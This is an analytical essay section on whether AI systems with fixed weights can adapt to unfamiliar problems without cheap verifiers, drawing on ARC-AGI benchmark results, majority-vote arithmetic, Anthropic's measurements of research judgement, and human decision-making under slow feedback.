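A language model's weights stay fixed while it answers, but the text in its prompt changes what it writes. Given three examples of an unfamiliar rule, it may apply the rule correctly to a fourth case. Researchers call this adapting in context. The ARC puzzles measure it, since each puzzle has its own rule.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the search system that held the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-2, the second and harder generation of these puzzles, in February 2026. Models from three companies produced up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle, some from the grids as text, some from slightly distorted pictures of them, and some by writing a program. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates with their full reasoning, and each selected the two it rated highest. The system submitted the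 two grids with the most points, because ARC allows two guesses. It scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle, while GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at $1.90.

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. It was a single model with no panel of judges, so a better generator seemed to have made the search unnecessary. Land had written that the gap between systems with such panels and their best single model would probably narrow.

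The model behind the second result can also search, within its chain of thought. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, in which they learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Such a model can propose a rule, work through the example pairs, find that the rule fails on the second pair and try another. The example pairs are in the prompt, so the model can check each rule against them, though working through a grid in text is less reliable than running a script. The model may try a dozen rules, but the user sees only one attempt, and because the reasoning is private, outsiders can't count how many rules it rejected.

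Training may also explain part of the performance. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that succeeded. New puzzles would then be much more familiar to the model. The foundation believes something like this has happened with leading models, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that used ARC's colour numbering in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. This shows that the model had been exposed to ARC data, but not how much its score depended on that exposure, and it isn't direct evidence about GPT-5.6.

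The best reply to the first counterexample is therefore that ARC-AGI-2 has cheap checks. The model could use one while solving the puzzle, and its developer could have used many more during training. The results show that a user may not need to build a loop, but not that a model can be right the first time on a problem that has no check during either training or solving.

### Games without instructions

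ARC-AGI-3, the third generation, removes the example pairs. It consists of small games on a 64 × 64 grid, and nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes a move or clicks on a cell, and then sees what changed. A level ends when the player meets a hidden winning condition.

The game gives the model two kinds of feedback. Reaching the next level is perfectly reliable evidence of success, but it happens rarely. The picture after each move shows, for example, that a key moved a block, but not whether moving the block was a good idea. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model never sees its score either.

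Blind trial and error fails when the verdict is the only feedback. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested its games, it required that a random player fail to beat any level after the introductory one within a million moves. The benchmark also rewards using few moves, so a player loses points by experimenting too much. To do well, a player has to learn how the game works from the pictures.

Early models mostly couldn't adapt without a cheap verifier. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models scored below 0.5%. They could often tell which action had caused a change but not the general rule behind it, and they sometimes beat a level without learning anything they could use on the next. Later models received the same feedback, which suggests that good feedback, like a good verifier, is not enough on its own.

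In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results at six reasoning levels.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
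| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserved its private reasoning between requests and condensed the conversation when it grew too long. OpenAI had already tested these two changes with GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness ARC Prize used at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI made the changes one after the other but published a score only for both combined, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

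Whether the higher figure counts is a fair question. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created ARC, rejected harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. The lower figure is still better for comparing different companies' models.

For premise 1, the gap between the columns matters more than either score. The games gave the same feedback in both. With the Provider Adapter, Astra's score hardly changed with how long it reasoned, while under the Standard harness it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Most of the difference came from what the system kept from its earlier moves, as we would expect from premise 1.

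Premise 2, that the verifier's verdicts determine what a loop keeps, is less well supported, because most of what Astra learned came from pictures that contained no verdict. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote programs that modelled each game, and in one case a script that compared its predictions with what happened next. A wrong prediction shows that the model has misunderstood the game, whether or not the move was useful. Any environment that responds to actions can provide this check without anyone defining success beforehand.

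These games are unusually easy to learn from, though. They respond at once, the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and the undo key reverses mistakes. ARC Prize warns that they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Its *Results* page shows GPT-6.2 at 100% by November 2026, but it doesn't name the harness, and by then developers had had months to train on similar games. The case for a cheap verifier therefore becomes a case for reliable feedback that is easy to obtain, which is a broader category but still excludes most diplomacy.

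### Counting votes

A system without a verifier can still ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. It works surprisingly well in arithmetic because there are many ways to go wrong, so mistakes tend to produce different answers, while sound reasoning leads to the same one.

Let r be the chance that an attempt gives the right answer and w the chance that it gives the most common wrong one. After N independent attempts, the right answer leads that wrong one by N(r − w) votes on average, while the random variation in the lead grows only in proportion to √N. If r is larger than w, enough votes make the right answer almost certain to win. It needs only a plurality, so a right answer that comes up 10% of the time will eventually win if every other answer comes up less often.

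The table assumes that all the remaining answers are scattered and rare.

| Right answer | Commonest wrong answer | One attempt | Vote of 100 | Vote of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 40% right | over 99% right | practically always right |
| 30% | 40% | 30% right | about 11% right | practically never right |

The first row is a counterexample to the claim as originally stated, because a loop of fixed components goes from unreliable to almost perfect without anything checking its answers. In the second row, the same procedure makes a mediocre model useless.

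On the public puzzles, Land's system stopped early when its first eight candidates largely agreed. It did so on 37 of the 167 test grids and was right on 36. The grid it got wrong had a key linking symbols to colours. The key was reversed in the test, but the models all applied it as it had worked in the examples. Generating more candidates would probably have added more votes for the same mistake.

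The other 130 grids were harder. On one puzzle, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong grid, eight agreed on another, and only one had the right grid. A vote with two guesses would have submitted both wrong grids. The judges chose the right one after comparing the candidates' reasoning. Over the whole set, at least one candidate was right on 144 grids. Voting would have solved 120 of them, and the judges solved 127. All seven extra successes came from minority answers. The judges also built one correct grid from parts of several wrong ones.

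The judges could also favor popular answers over correct ones. In one puzzle, water flowed downwards in the examples, but the test added walls to block it. Most candidates ignored the walls, and the judges favored those and dismissed the few correct ones. This was one of 17 grids on which the judges passed over a correct candidate.

Voting selects the model's most common answer, so its accuracy is limited to the share of problems on which that answer is right. Brown and colleagues' mathematics results showed that this share can be far below coverage. The most common answer is also more likely to be wrong when the problem is unfamiliar.

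Voting also requires answers that can match. Two numbers or two grids are either the same or not, but two plans for entering a new market will never match word for word. A company could instead compare the plans on one yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a rival. But with only two possible answers, all the wrong votes go to the same answer instead of being split among many. Voting then helps only if the model is right on that question more than half the time, and the company has no way to find out whether it is.

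### Skill from work that can be checked

A medical student who has spent years on exam questions that each have a known answer will usually be better at judging a case without one. Practice on mathematics and code might similarly improve a model's first attempts at strategy, even if nobody builds a verifier for strategy.

Evidence that a system can adapt without a cheap verifier is disputed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives an optimistic account, in which every capability the company can measure has so far followed the same curve, including ones that feel "squishier", such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

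Anthropic also tested models' research judgement, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It favoured the best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

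A Claude model did the judging in both measurements, and the previous sections gave several reasons to worry about that. The second also uses only moments where the researcher had gone wrong, as Anthropic points out, so it can't show that models choose better than people in general. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points. For code quality, Anthropic relies largely on its employees' opinions, which differ.

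"The same curve" is also hard to interpret here. On a task with an exact check, making a small training program run faster, Claude's average speed-up went from about 3 times to about 52 times in eleven months. That increase and the rise from 51% to 64% have no common scale, so the comparison shows only that both went up, which is a weaker finding than that they followed the same curve. "Every capability we can measure" also leaves out, by definition, whatever nobody can measure, much as Wei's list of solved benchmarks left out the tasks that never became benchmarks.

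The philosopher Toby Ord disputes that skills without a clear check will follow the same curve as skills with one. He argues that AI forecasts go wrong partly by assuming that AI research is just hill-climbing or just programming. Hill-climbing means making small changes and keeping those that raise a score. A system can become very good at this and still be poor at choosing which score to raise.

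Anthropic has a partial answer. It accepts that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. But it thinks that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. So the two sides disagree about research as well as about models. A system without good judgement about goals could still speed up research enormously if nearly all of it is hill-climbing, but if the rare choices of direction matter most, faster hill-climbing could take a company a long way in the wrong direction.

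Andrej Karpathy, who published the autoresearch loop, is closer to Ord on this point. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he thinks fields such as programming, where training can reward right answers, gain more than writing or consulting. He may well be right, but gains in consulting are also harder to see.

Some of the evidence described earlier suggests wider improvement. Human graders found broad gains across thousands of text-based tasks, and scores on freelance projects rose quickly. But newer models also have more data, more human feedback and better software, so we can't tell from the rising scores whether practice on mathematics and code was responsible. Testing this would require training two copies of a model, identical except that one gets extra practice on problems with exact answers, and having experts grade both on work such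 as policy advice without knowing which was which. Neither Anthropic's measurements nor Karpathy's argument includes that comparison.

Even if transfer turns out to be strong, it would improve the first attempt more than the search. A model that writes a good strategy 40% of the time instead of 10% is far more useful, but its owner still can't tell which of 20 strategies to keep.

### Decisions that people make without a test

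In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy and his advisers had about a week to decide what to do, in a situation nobody had faced before. On the first day they mainly discussed an air strike. By 22 October they had chosen a naval blockade, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

Kennedy's advisers had no useful verifier during the Cuban missile crisis, but they had some substitutes. They criticized one another's plans, mainly by asking what the Soviet Union would do next. They also chose to start with a blockade, which let them learn from the Soviet response. They could watch whether Soviet ships turned back, and could still order an air strike if the ships didn't. Starting with an air strike would have removed that choice. The blockade split one irreversible decision into several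 smaller ones, with feedback in between.

The good outcome doesn't prove that these checks were adequate. By arguing, the group could find weak inferences, but it couldn't discover facts that none of its members knew. Kennedy didn't know that the Soviet Union already had tactical nuclear weapons on the island, and American intelligence had badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops. An invasion, which some advisers favoured, could have been catastrophic.

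Central banks routinely act on slow feedback. A change in interest rates can take more than a year to have its full effect on inflation, and by then oil prices or a new government may have affected inflation too. The banks usually change rates in small steps and reconsider every few weeks. They also watch earlier signals, such as wages and borrowing. These signals are vicarious selectors, and economists have decades of data for comparing them with later inflation.

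Markets can adapt with an even slower check because they run so many trials at once. Thousands of firms try different strategies, some go bankrupt, and others copy the survivors. No director has to know why a strategy worked. But this verifier is extremely expensive, because investors lose money and employees lose their jobs when firms fail. It also isn't very accurate. If 1,000 directors each made five major decisions by tossing a coin, about 31 would get all five right. Some of what looks like good judgement under poor feedback must be luck.

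The original claim concerns components that do not learn, so a defender could exclude people, who learn all the time. That no longer settles the matter, because Astra carried lessons through a long game in its record of earlier moves, even though its weights were fixed. A similar system could in principle advise a central bank, keeping notes for years and revising its advice as the figures come in. Nobody has shown that such notes would remain useful over years instead of hundreds of moves.

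People also have a lot of practice with quick feedback. A politician sees within seconds whether a remark has annoyed someone, and has had thousands of conversations before her first important negotiation. If she applies some of what she learned from them to decisions she can't quickly check, then human judgement is itself a case of transfer, and a fairly encouraging one for AI.

A machine loses most of its speed advantage in these fields. It can write 10,000 monetary policies in an afternoon, but it still has to wait a year to learn next year's inflation. Inflation also depends on how millions of people react, so a simulation can predict it only if its designers already know roughly what those people will do.

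### A weaker claim

The original claim is therefore wrong as worded. A system with fixed components can do well on an unfamiliar problem without a cheap verifier if its first answer is good or the answer it gives most often is right. It can also learn from observations as well as verdicts, and use slow feedback if it has time.

A more defensible version of the claim is that, with fixed components, drawing more candidates improves on the generator's own best guess only to the extent that the system has further information that separates good candidates from bad ones. That information may come from a test, a judge, a person or the response to an action. When it is hard to get, slow or unreliable, more computing will bring only small gains. Internal reasoning counts as search on this view, so it should help most when the problem contains something to check answers against, such as the examples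 in ARC tasks.

The most direct evidence against this would be a system that, without a cheap verifier, keeps getting better at its work as it uses more computing on each problem, with its weights fixed and no outside feedback. Its owners could have it write business forecasts or research proposals on computing budgets of $10, $100 and $1,000, record the one it selects at each budget, and wait for the results. Steady gains like those on programming problems would be very hard to reconcile with the weaker claim. Gains that stopped at $100 would fit it, because a model usually needs some time to find its own best guess.

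The ARC games offer a quicker test. Researchers could delay the pictures by 50 moves, or make some of them false, without changing the rules. If Astra's successors did about as well as before with the same number of moves, cheap and reliable feedback would matter much less than claimed.

Strong transfer from mathematics and code wouldn't refute the weaker claim, because such transfer concerns the generator. But if first attempts at strategy or policy became nearly always good, few people would need to search for better ones, and the claim would be true but unimportant.
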